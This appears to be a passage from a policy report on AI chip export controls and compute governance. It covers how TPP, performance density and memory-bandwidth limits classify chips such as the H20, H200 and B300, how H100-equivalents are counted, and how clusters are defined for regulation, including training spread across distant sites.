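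Under clause .b, exporters may have to notify BIS before they ship certain chips, and BIS may restrict those chips later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "grey zone" of chips that fall below the main density limit but still undermine the rule's purpose.

A further clause, 3A090.c, applies to memory rather than processors, and BIS added it only after designers had found another way round the limits.

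### From transfer speed to density

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it exceeded both 4,800 on an earlier form of TPP and a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and the rest of the system. Requiring both was reasonable because chips in a large training run have to exchange gradients, and fast chips with slow links spend more time waiting.

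NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, met both conditions. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, multiplied by 16, give 4,992, and its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second. For China, NVIDIA made the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, the slower links were enough to exempt the A800. NVIDIA adapted the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

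BIS later concluded that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models almost as well as those it did. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800s, which have slower links between chips than the H100s used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet both training runs reached about the same share of their chips' 16-bit peak. The comparison is imperfect because the models have different designs, and DeepSeek used mostly 8-bit arithmetic and worked hard to reduce traffic between chips. But it suggests that a skilled developer could make up for much of the performance lost to slower links.

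In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the controls. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS added the density test to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". The test partly addresses this "slicing" problem, which Reuel and colleagues also raise. A seller can still offer a chip with a modest TPP, but has to spread that performance over more silicon, which raises the manufacturing cost of each unit of computing.

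### The H20 and the turn to memory

NVIDIA responded with three more chips for China, each just below a different limit. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, under the floor of 1,600. The L20's TPP of 1,912 was over the floor, but its density of 3.14 was under the limit of 3.2. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, under the limit of 2,400, and a density of 2.9.

The H20 uses the same die design as the H100 but has only 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed would take almost seven H20s, each with its own large die and memory. For pre-training, the density limit worked as BIS intended. But NVIDIA had no reason to weaken the parts of the chip that BIS didn't measure. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and reads it at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Its links to other chips are as fast as the H100's.

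These properties matter most when a model generates text. By 2024, developers were also having models generate a lot of text during reinforcement learning. A chip that generates text efficiently can therefore contribute to training even if it is slow at updating weights.

In December 2024, BIS extended its hardware controls to memory. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the controls had until then focused on processors. The new clause, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. It applies when memory bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the package. A typical stack of the generation used in the H100 delivers 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. The memory in a gaming card usually comes in separate packages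 that deliver well under 1.

Clause .c prevents Chinese chip designers from buying the memory for their own processors, but doesn't cover a finished product that combines memory and logic and mainly does processing. The H20, which has 96 gigabytes of the same memory, was therefore still outside the rule. In April 2025 the US government closed this gap by letter, without rewriting the clauses. NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In July NVIDIA said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

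A regulator can issue a letter quickly, and chip designers can't plan around an unpublished limit. But other companies can't tell from a letter to NVIDIA exactly which of their own chips the limit covers, and regulators in other countries can't copy the letter.

### The limits of January 2026

Memory bandwidth entered the published limits for processors in January 2026, when BIS relaxed its licensing policy for China. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse a licence to send an advanced chip there. Under the final rule in the Federal Register (2026), it considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP of less than 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of it. The rule gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

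The table uses the makers' published speeds for dense arithmetic.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position in 3A090 | Below both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Outside the clauses; licence required by letter in 2025 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Clause .a | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Clause .a | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Clause .a | No |
| B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Clause .a | No |

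The MI325X is less than half a per cent below the TPP limit, so BIS probably set that limit with the chip in mind. NVIDIA's B200 and B300, from the generation after the H200, far exceed both limits. An applicant who mistakenly used sparse speeds would calculate a TPP of 31,664 for the H200 and conclude that it didn't qualify.

A chip below the limits isn't guaranteed a licence. It must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must show that exports won't delay American orders. The total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, can be at most half the total that American customers have received from the same product. If those customers have received 100,000 H200s, at most 50,000 can go to China and Macau. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so applications to re-export the same chip from a third country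 still face a presumption of refusal.

The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample before each shipment leaves and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth stated in the application. For an ordinary classification, BIS instead assumes that a chip's peak speed is the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

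### Which specification matters for which workload

Pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the same utilisation, H20s would have needed about 206 million. A slower chip spends less time waiting for data, so its utilisation might be higher, but even at double the utilisation the H20s would have needed about 103 million chip-hours.

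The speed of text generation depends on memory bandwidth when a chip serves few users, and increasingly on arithmetic speed as it serves more. A chip running a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each must read all 70 gigabytes from memory once to produce one more token for every user. The H20's memory allows this 57 times a second and the H100's 48 times, so the H20 is about 19 per cent faster for a single user. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 at about 295. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 users, and the H100 is faster above that number.

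Memory capacity changes this result. The chip has to store a cache of data on each conversation as well as the weights. For a model with the same design as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the cache for a 1,000-token conversation takes about a third of a gigabyte. The weights leave 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for about 30 conversations, and 26 on an H20, enough for about 79. With that many conversations, and allowing for the time to read their caches, an H100 would generate at most about 1,260 tokens per second and an H20 about 2,100. In practice, operators spread a model over several chips, which leaves more room on each and reduces the H20's advantage. They also have to process users' prompts, which depends on arithmetic speed because the chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together.

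The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, and therefore the same total processing performance (TPP), but 43 per cent more memory bandwidth and 76 per cent more memory capacity. In NVIDIA's 2024 results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the H200 was up to 45 per cent faster at running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Part of that gain came from running the H200 at higher power.

Memory capacity also determines how many chips are needed to run a large model. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, which is too little. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes, as do three MI325Xs, which is enough to hold the model with some room left for data from users' conversations.

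Interconnect matters in both training and generation when a job is too big for one chip. If an operator splits each layer of a model across several chips, the chips have to exchange results many times for every token they generate. The A800 and H800 had slower links within the server but could still reach other servers over an ordinary network, so their owners could reduce the slowdown by sending less data over the weakened links. The effect of an interconnect limit therefore depends on how well engineers can rearrange the work, so interconnect is a less stable basis for a rule than arithmetic or memory bandwidth.

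A rule-writer should therefore decide which workload matters before choosing a specification. If the concern is very large pre-training runs, TPP is a good measure. If the concern is how many copies of a model somebody can run, memory bandwidth and capacity matter at least as much. Reinforcement learning uses both chips suited to arithmetic and chips suited to memory-heavy work, so a limit on arithmetic alone will miss the chips that generate the model's attempts.

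### H100-equivalents

Data centres usually contain several types of chip. To describe them with one number, analysts often convert each chip into H100-equivalents, and some proposed limits on clusters use the same unit. The conversion is a simple division:

H100-equivalents per chip = the chip's score ÷ the H100's score

The result depends on which score goes into it.

| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By TPP | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
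|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

A shipment of 10,000 H20s is equivalent to about 1,500 H100s by TPP and about 12,000 by memory bandwidth. Both figures are correct, so an H100-equivalent count is almost useless unless the report states which measure it used. The B200 is the easiest chip to convert to H100 equivalents because it improved on the H100 by a similar factor on each measure.

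The B300's two arithmetic scores differ because of 4-bit numbers. When a chip runs twice as fast with half the bits, its TPP stays the same. The B200 follows this pattern down to 4 bits. For the B300, NVIDIA kept the 8-bit speed at about 4,500 trillion operations per second but raised the 4-bit speed to about 13,500 trillion, three times the 8-bit speed. The B300's TPP would be 36,000 at 8 bits, the same as the B200's, but it is 54,000 at 4 bits. The highest figure counts, so the B300's TPP is 50 per cent above the B200's. A developer who trains in 8 or 16 bits gains nothing from the faster 4-bit format.

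A rule that uses H100-equivalents has to name the specification, the number format and whether the speed is for dense or sparse computation, or the unit has no fixed meaning. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access avoids the conversion by adding up the chips' TPP. A rule meant to cover both training and inference could compare each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth with the H100's and use the larger ratio. An H20 would then count as 1.2 H100-equivalents, which overstates its value for pre-training but prevents a large inference facility from being counted as a very small one.

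### Gaming cards and unusual designs

Chips that aren't "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" are exempt from the limits in 3A090 if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. NVIDIA's RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and a density of 8.2, so clause .a would cover it if NVIDIA marketed it for data centres, but it is exempt because it is a gaming card. A gaming card with a TPP above 4,800 is covered, though the exporter may be able to use a licence exception. The RTX 4090 is covered because its TPP is about 5,300, and NVIDIA made a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

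This test depends on what the maker intended and how it advertises the product. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have already connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI. Still, the test spares millions of ordinary buyers from the rules, and gaming cards are poorly suited to large models. The 4080, for example, has 16 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to other cards. The ceiling of 4,800 limits how much a maker can gain by relabelling a data-centre chip.

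Putting several dies in one package can change a chip's classification. A die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 400 square millimetres is below the TPP floor of 1,600 by itself. Two of them in one package have a combined TPP of 3,000 and the same density of 3.75, so clause .b covers the package. Counting the dies together is sensible because software can use closely connected dies as one large chip, and both the B200 and the B300 consist of two large dies. But as a result, the dies' manufacturer may not know whether the final product is controlled.

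The American company Cerebras makes wafer-scale chips, each built from almost a whole wafer, the disc of silicon that other makers cut into dozens of dies. Its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, and Cerebras advertises 125,000 trillion operations per second, apparently with sparsity. If the dense speed at 16 bits is a tenth of that, the TPP is 200,000, about 13 times that of an H100, but the density is 4.3. A rule based only on density would put this chip below an L4. The separate limit on TPP prevents that mistake, but a rule that counted chips regardless of size would count a WSE-3 as one chip.

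BIS names Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) among the types of chip that 3A090 covers. Google publishes its chips' speeds but not their die areas, which are needed to calculate density. At 197 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the TPU v5e has a TPP of about 3,150. If its die is smaller than about 532 square millimetres, its density is over 5.92 and clause .a applies. If the die is larger, clause .b applies. Google can easily work out which clause applies, but a customs officer or foreign regulator can't do so from public figures. Faster TPUs with a TPP above 4,800 fall under clause .a whatever their die area.

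The 2026 limit on memory bandwidth also misses some designs. "Total DRAM bandwidth" includes high-bandwidth memory and the memory used in gaming cards, but not memory built into the processor's own die. The first chip from Groq, an American designer of inference chips, has a TPP of about 6,000 and reads its built-in memory at 80,000 gigabytes per second, more than twelve times the limit. Because it uses no DRAM for the model's weights, its bandwidth under the definition is zero. The built-in memory holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits would need about 300 of these chips. This small capacity makes the omission less important, but a definition that included all memory would be safer.

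### When a chip factory must assume the worst

Most AI chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. A separate company often tests and packages the chips. If a designer lies about a chip's performance, the foundry may break export law without realising it. BIS calls this risk "not hypothetical". In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that the United States had cut off from advanced foundries, and found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

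BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090, such as NVIDIA's L4, which has about 36 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Foundries also can't easily calculate TPP from a design file, and their contracts may forbid them from analysing the file. They do know which manufacturing process they are using and how large the die is.

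The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the starting assumption. If a logic chip uses a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or non-planar transistors, the foundry or packager must presume that clause .a covers it and that it is meant for a data centre. The presumption can be overcome in one of these ways:

- The designer is on BIS's list of approved companies, which began with 33 names, including NVIDIA, Alphabet, Apple and Cerebras, or qualifies as "authorised".
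- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company from a second approved list, which began with 24 names, gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text has no higher figure for 2028, so the general limit of 30 billion presumably applies again that year. As printed, the operative note attaches the presumption to packages below the limits, which appears to be a drafting error because BIS describes the opposite in its explanation.

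A foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the maximum number the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a hypothetical process fits 130 million, a 200-square-millimetre die could have at most 26 billion transistors and would pass, while a 250-square-millimetre die could have 32.5 billion, which is too many. Real designs rarely fill all the space, so the foundry may then use standard software to count the transistors in the design file. An attestation removes only the presumption, so a chip similar to the L4 could pass in 2029 with 36 billion transistors but still fall under clause .a because of its TPP and performance density.

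Authorised designer status was meant to be temporary. Designers had to have their headquarters in Taiwan or a country on either of two lists of US partners, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and give the foundry information, which the foundry reported to BIS every quarter. From 13 April 2026, the 2025 text also required a designer to have applied for approval, and the status would end 180 days after the application.

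In November 2026 BIS tightened the system in the same rule that restricts remote access. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule amends the presumptions for foundries and packagers. According to Holland & Knight, they now need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The 2025 version relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of controls from the end of the Biden administration. BIS had said it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule and has now formally withdrawn it. The new rule gives the foundry controls their own basis.

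The change is likely to disrupt chip design companies in Israel immediately, unless BIS has already approved them, because Israel is on neither list of partner countries and its companies can't become authorised. A company's location is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether an engineer has described a chip honestly. According to National Law Review, BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so affected companies can still ask for changes.

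### Industry's objections

Many companies objected to the 2022 limits because they couldn't calculate the measure the limits used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises and answers their comments. One commenter pointed out that the measure counted "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition. BIS agreed. After working on the wording with its technical advisers from industry, it replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), which counts only multiply-accumulate operations.

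Makers of programmable chips had a harder problem because customers decide after purchase how to connect the circuits, so the chip has no fixed arithmetic speed when it leaves the factory. BIS considered publishing a manual but decided to simplify the text instead. The current formula uses the theoretical maximum speed, which at least gives everyone the same standard, although for a programmable chip it may be well above what any customer achieves.

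Another objection was that the limits covered too much. The original wording referred to manipulating bits, which every network router does, and BIS replied that it hadn't meant to cover telecommunications equipment. A commenter also asked BIS to exempt computers that contain a single controlled chip, unless the maker had put the chip inside to avoid a licence. BIS refused, because the exemption would let exporters get round the chip limits by shipping finished computers.

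Some commenters thought that the rules as a whole were too complex, and that smaller companies would either break them by accident or stop selling harmless products to be safe. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but it simplified the clauses and published more guidance. Confusion still arises easily, even in BIS's own document. In reply to a question, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer speed condition in 3A090, although the revised limits no longer contain it.

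BIS has answered the complaints about unclear definitions well, but it has responded less convincingly to the objection that a chip's theoretical peak is a poor guide to what it can do in practice. Measured performance would be more realistic, but it depends on the model, the software and the skill of the engineers, and a maker could delay its best software until the chip had passed the test. Peak speed is easier to verify and harder to dispute. The H20 shows the drawback of relying on it, because a buyer could calculate the chip's TPP exactly and still learn almost nothing about how well it generates text.

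## Deciding which groups of chips count as a cluster

A limit on the performance of each chip does not limit how many chips someone can collect. Rules on clusters count chips together, so they need a test for when separate machines belong to the same cluster. Two servers in one rack clearly do, but the answer is less clear for two servers in one building with different owners, or for two buildings a thousand kilometres apart that train a single model. A definition can refer to the machines' total speed, memory, location or owner, the network between them, or the job they share.

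### Four definitions

US export law has included such a test since October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports for use in supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to a note to the definition, the volume corresponds to 6,400 square feet of racks that each measure 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 400 racks. The volume may include the empty floor between racks and adjacent floors of the same building.

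Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and could in theory perform a combined 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A is linked to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

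In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule to carry out the order, published in the Federal Register (2024). It reportedly kept the 10²⁰ threshold and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Owners would have had to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The comment period closed in October 2024, and BIS appears not to have finalised the rule before the order was revoked in January 2025.

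The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which would limit the size of training runs worldwide, sets a much lower threshold for clusters. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing speed or memory. Chips count as networked if they share a site, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has connected them to work on a job together. Covered clusters would have to be kept in declared facilities and monitored.

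| Text | Size | Connection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export definition of a supercomputer | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | Within 41,600 cubic feet | In the regulations as of August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second | One data centre and over 100 Gbit/s | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Reportedly 10²⁰ operations per second | Reportedly over 300 Gbit/s | Proposed September 2024, apparently never finalised |
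| Treaty draft | Over 16 H100-equivalents of speed or memory | Same site, over 25 Gbit/s, or joint work | Proposal |

The sizes differ so much because the texts have different purposes. BIS justified its 2024 proposal by the needs of the defence industry. The government wanted to know how many American companies had the hardware to build advanced models, and a survey of industrial strength can ignore small sites. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in secret, so their main concern is a small site that nobody knows about.

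### The number format changes the count

Executive Order 14110 set its limit in "integer or floating-point operations" per second, without specifying a bit length. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the limit was about 101,000 H100s if operations are counted at 16 bits and about 50,500 if they are counted at 8. The gap is wider for NVIDIA's newer B300, which also supports 4-bit operations.

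| Format | H100s needed for 10²⁰ | B300s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,400 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,200 |
| 4-bit | Not available | 7,400 |

The order's phrase "for training AI" narrows the choice a little. An owner could argue that 4-bit speed is irrelevant if developers rarely train in that format, but the argument would weaken once they began to. A limit on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bit length, removes most of the ambiguity. At 16 bits, 10²⁰ operations per second equals a TPP of 1.6 billion, which about 101,000 H100s reach whether the owner uses their 16-bit or 8-bit speed.

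The supercomputer definition sets its thresholds in the formats of scientific computing, at 100 petaflops for 64-bit operations or 200 petaflops for 32-bit operations. An H100 can perform 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second using its matrix circuits, so about 1,500 H100s meet the 64-bit threshold. A B300 performs little more than 1 trillion, because NVIDIA gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic, so meeting the same threshold would take around 80,000 B300s. The definition remains useful for such chips only because of the 32-bit threshold, which about 2,700 B300s reach. If the definition had included only the 64-bit format, the newest AI clusters would have dropped out of it as they grew more powerful.

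Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by the H100's 16-bit speed or by its TPP, which they treat as interchangeable. The two measures are interchangeable for the H100 but not for the B300, where it takes eight chips to exceed the limit by 16-bit speed and only five by TPP. The draft elsewhere bases the total on the sum of the chips' TPP, so the stricter count of five probably applies. Anyone checking the arithmetic could also confuse two quantities that both equal 15,824, the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 × 16 chips). Confusing them gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 16.

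### Do the cluster limit and the run limit fit together?

Many rules limit both the size of a training run, in total operations, and the size of a cluster, in operations per second. The hardware formula for training compute, rearranged, connects them:

cluster speed = run size ÷ (utilisation × running time in seconds)

The table applies it to H100s that train at 16 bits and reach 40 per cent of their peak speed.

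| Run size (FLOP) | H100s for 30 days | H100s for 90 days | H100s for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 98 | 33 | 8 |
| 10²⁴ | 975 | 325 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 9,750 | 3,250 | 800 |
| 10²⁶ | 97,500 | 32,500 | 8,000 |

Under Executive Order 14110, developers had to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. A site with 32,500 H100s could complete such a run in 90 days, yet it was well below the cluster limit on either reading of the number format, so cluster reporting would have given no warning of the run. To cover every site that could finish a reportable run in 90 days, the cluster limit would have had to be about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly a third of the actual limit. This gap mattered little as long as developers reported their runs honestly, but it would have mattered if officials had used the list of clusters to look for unreported runs.

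Another clause of the order made the mismatch worse. It told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that might help with cyberattacks. In the interim, the order presumed that a model might do so only if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met all three tests. The run on 32,500 H100s would have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, but its cluster would have been too small. The presumption would also not have covered a customer who split the same run between two data centres.

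In the treaty draft, the two limits are much closer. At 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring starts, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, above which training is prohibited. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and get 7.3 days and two years. Either way, the owner of an unmonitored cluster can easily exceed the lower limit, so compliance with it depends partly on the owner's honesty. The upper limit is impractical to reach, though less so under Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

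The cluster definition is a worse fit for the draft's separate limit on post-training, 10²³ operations, which would apply to existing models. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. The draft limits post-training because anyone can download the weights of some powerful models and improve them, but the cluster definition leaves people enough hardware to do so. Making a prohibited run take at least a year through the cluster limit alone would require lowering it to about three H100s.

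These conversions also go out of date. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. After four years it would be 1/81 of the original amount, and 16 H100s could reach in about 23 days a capability that would have taken them five years at the start. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting research on AI algorithms. Without such restrictions, a cluster limit of this kind has to fall over time to offer the same protection.

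### Why training needs fast links

Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange gradients at every step. Suppose two sites, each with 1,000 H100s, train a model with 70 billion weights. Each site processes 4 million tokens per step, which takes about 4 seconds at 40 per cent utilisation. The gradients take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so sending them takes about 11 seconds. If the chips wait for the exchange to finish, they are idle for almost three-quarters of the time.

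Inside a data centre, the servers can spread this traffic across hundreds of links, so the wait is short. Some ways of dividing a job demand even more of the network. When a model is too large for one server, developers may split individual layers among chips, which must then exchange results many times within each step.

This is why network speed looks like a good test of whether machines form a cluster. O'Gara and colleagues consider fast links essential for training frontier models with current techniques, and suggest building limits on them into the hardware. Manufacturers would sell chips in fixed groups, with fast connections within each group and very slow connections to anything outside it, so that an owner could not easily combine several groups for a large training run. The limits could depend on what the owner was permitted to do.

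The wording of a speed threshold matters as much as the number. A common version of Ethernet, the standard technology for computer networks, runs at exactly 100 Gbit/s, so the executive order's "over 100 Gbit/s" excludes it. The order also didn't specify whether the figure referred to one cable, one server or the whole network. The treaty draft adds up the bandwidth between all the servers, so three servers with 10 Gbit/s links between each pair have 30 Gbit/s and are over its limit, although no single link comes near it. This prevents an owner from escaping the test by using many slow connections. But the total grows with the number of machines, and a rule has to specify which links to add.

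### Training across distant sites

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that reduces traffic between sites. Each site trains a full copy of the model on its own data for several hundred steps without contacting the others. The sites then exchange the changes in their weights and use the average change to update a shared model, from which they start the next round. In the original experiments, with up to 400 million weights and eight groups of chips, DiLoCo performed as well as training that synchronised at every step, with 500 times less communication.

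In the example with two sites, the sites exchange 140 gigabytes once every 500 steps, or about every 35 minutes. A 100 Gbit/s link does this in 11 seconds, so the chips spend about half a per cent of their time waiting. The traffic averages about half a gigabit per second in each direction, which is a two-hundredth of the speed in the executive order and a fiftieth of the one in the treaty draft. Later versions of the method round the changes to fewer bits or send them gradually while the chips continue to compute.

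Copies of a model diverge while they train separately, and averaging them can produce a worse model than one trained on all the data. The loss in quality tends to grow with the number of sites and the time between exchanges, so developers may need to process more tokens to make up for it. Even if the method matches ordinary training on a small model, it may not do so on the largest ones.

Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra in 2023 across several data centres, synchronising at every step over its own network. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4.5 in multiple data centres too. Both were among the largest models of their time, but neither company published the model's size, the speed of the links between sites or how much efficiency it lost by splitting the run.

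The runs with more detailed records used the public internet and were far smaller. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with a variant of DiLoCo. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part at once, each with eight H100s, and the links between them carried at most a few gigabits per second. The company reported that the chips spent 83 per cent of the time computing, or 96 per cent when all the servers were in the United States. The run took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. The largest such run with published details appears to be Covenant-72B, from 2026. Its developers reported 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, which implies 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

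So far, wealthy companies with private cables can train a frontier model across sites, while people who rely on the public internet have trained only much smaller models. A test applied to one data centre at a time already misses the first group. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings exceeded the executive order's limit in total at 16 bits, but neither building reached it alone. INTELLECT-1 shows that the problem also arises at smaller scale. Each of its servers had half the speed that the treaty draft permits without monitoring, but together they did six times the computation at which monitoring starts.

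The draft's third test, whether someone has connected the chips "to perform workloads together", does cover INTELLECT-1, because it applies at any distance and any link speed. As a legal definition, it is the best of the connection tests because it describes what the rule-writer cares about, but an inspector can't see a shared job by looking at one server in one room. Prime Intellect announced its run publicly, but someone breaking a ban wouldn't, and the other two tests, which an inspector can apply on the spot, would not reveal the connection.

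*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, considers what a regulator could do if distributed training of dangerous models became practical. The regulator could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or, if that wasn't enough, reduce their permitted size, although tracking chips would then become harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. The paper concedes that competent adversaries might get past the internet providers. Their traffic would be hard to spot by volume, because half a gigabit per second is about what 20 households use to stream ultra-high-definition films. A provider would have to recognise its pattern instead.

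### Why memory belongs in the definition

A site that exchanges data with the others only every half hour has to hold the whole model in its own memory, because it would need any weights stored elsewhere many times a second. The memory at each site therefore limits the size of the model that the sites can train together. Adding sites raises the total speed but not this limit.

*MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling the performance of machine-learning systems, treats memory capacity and memory bandwidth as separate limits. Capacity matters more for defining a cluster, and training needs much more of it than inference does. One common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the 1,280 gigabytes in the treaty draft, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, would hold at most 80 billion weights, with no room left for the intermediate results of the forward pass.

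A memory limit makes large models slower or harder to train on small sites, but not impossible. *MLSYSIM* points out that developers need far less memory if they train only a small set of added weights, or if they discard intermediate results and recompute them later. The first method restricts what the training can change, and the second takes more computation.

Speed and memory also don't increase together from chip to chip, so limiting one does little to limit the other. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that cluster limits based only on speed leave a loophole for distributed training, and that a memory limit narrows it. Scher and colleagues added memory to their definition for this reason, though they consider it less important overall than operations per second.

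The memory test also covers some harmless machines. A server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips has the speed of fewer than 11 H100s but 2,048 gigabytes of memory, so it is a covered cluster by itself. A hospital might buy one to run a large model for its doctors without sending patients' data elsewhere. Under the treaty draft, the hospital would have to keep the server in a declared facility or use one remotely.

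### One building, several owners

Location tests are popular because an inspector can apply them with a tape measure. The supercomputer definition, for example, sets a maximum volume. When racks were less powerful, this was a reasonable substitute for close connection, since a machine of that speed that filled a much larger hall needed long cables. Today, about 35 of NVIDIA's current 72-chip racks reach 200 petaflops at 32 bits, and the volume could hold 400 racks. To avoid the definition by spreading such a machine out, an owner would have to leave more than nine-tenths of the space empty. Whether a machine meets the definition therefore now depends almost entirely on its speed, and rarely on the volume it occupies.

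Sharing a site is a broader test. One of the treaty draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers, with eight H100s each, in the same building. The definition doesn't require the servers to have the same owner or be connected to each other. If three start-ups in the same office block each bought one, the three servers would together form a covered cluster, even though none of the start-ups had set out to create one. The wording also refers to "any set of AI chips or networked cluster". Read literally, "any set" requires neither a network nor a shared building, which would make the connection tests pointless. The phrase may be meant to cover unsold chips in a warehouse, and a final text would have to make that clear.

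This is manageable in a treaty because the duty falls on governments, which can decide who has to move. It would be unfair in a domestic law that fines individual owners. Such a law could add together only chips that have the same owner, operator or job. A company could get around an ownership test by putting each server in a separate subsidiary, so the law would also have to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent company. The US rule on remote access takes account of the customer's parent company and of "linked data centers".

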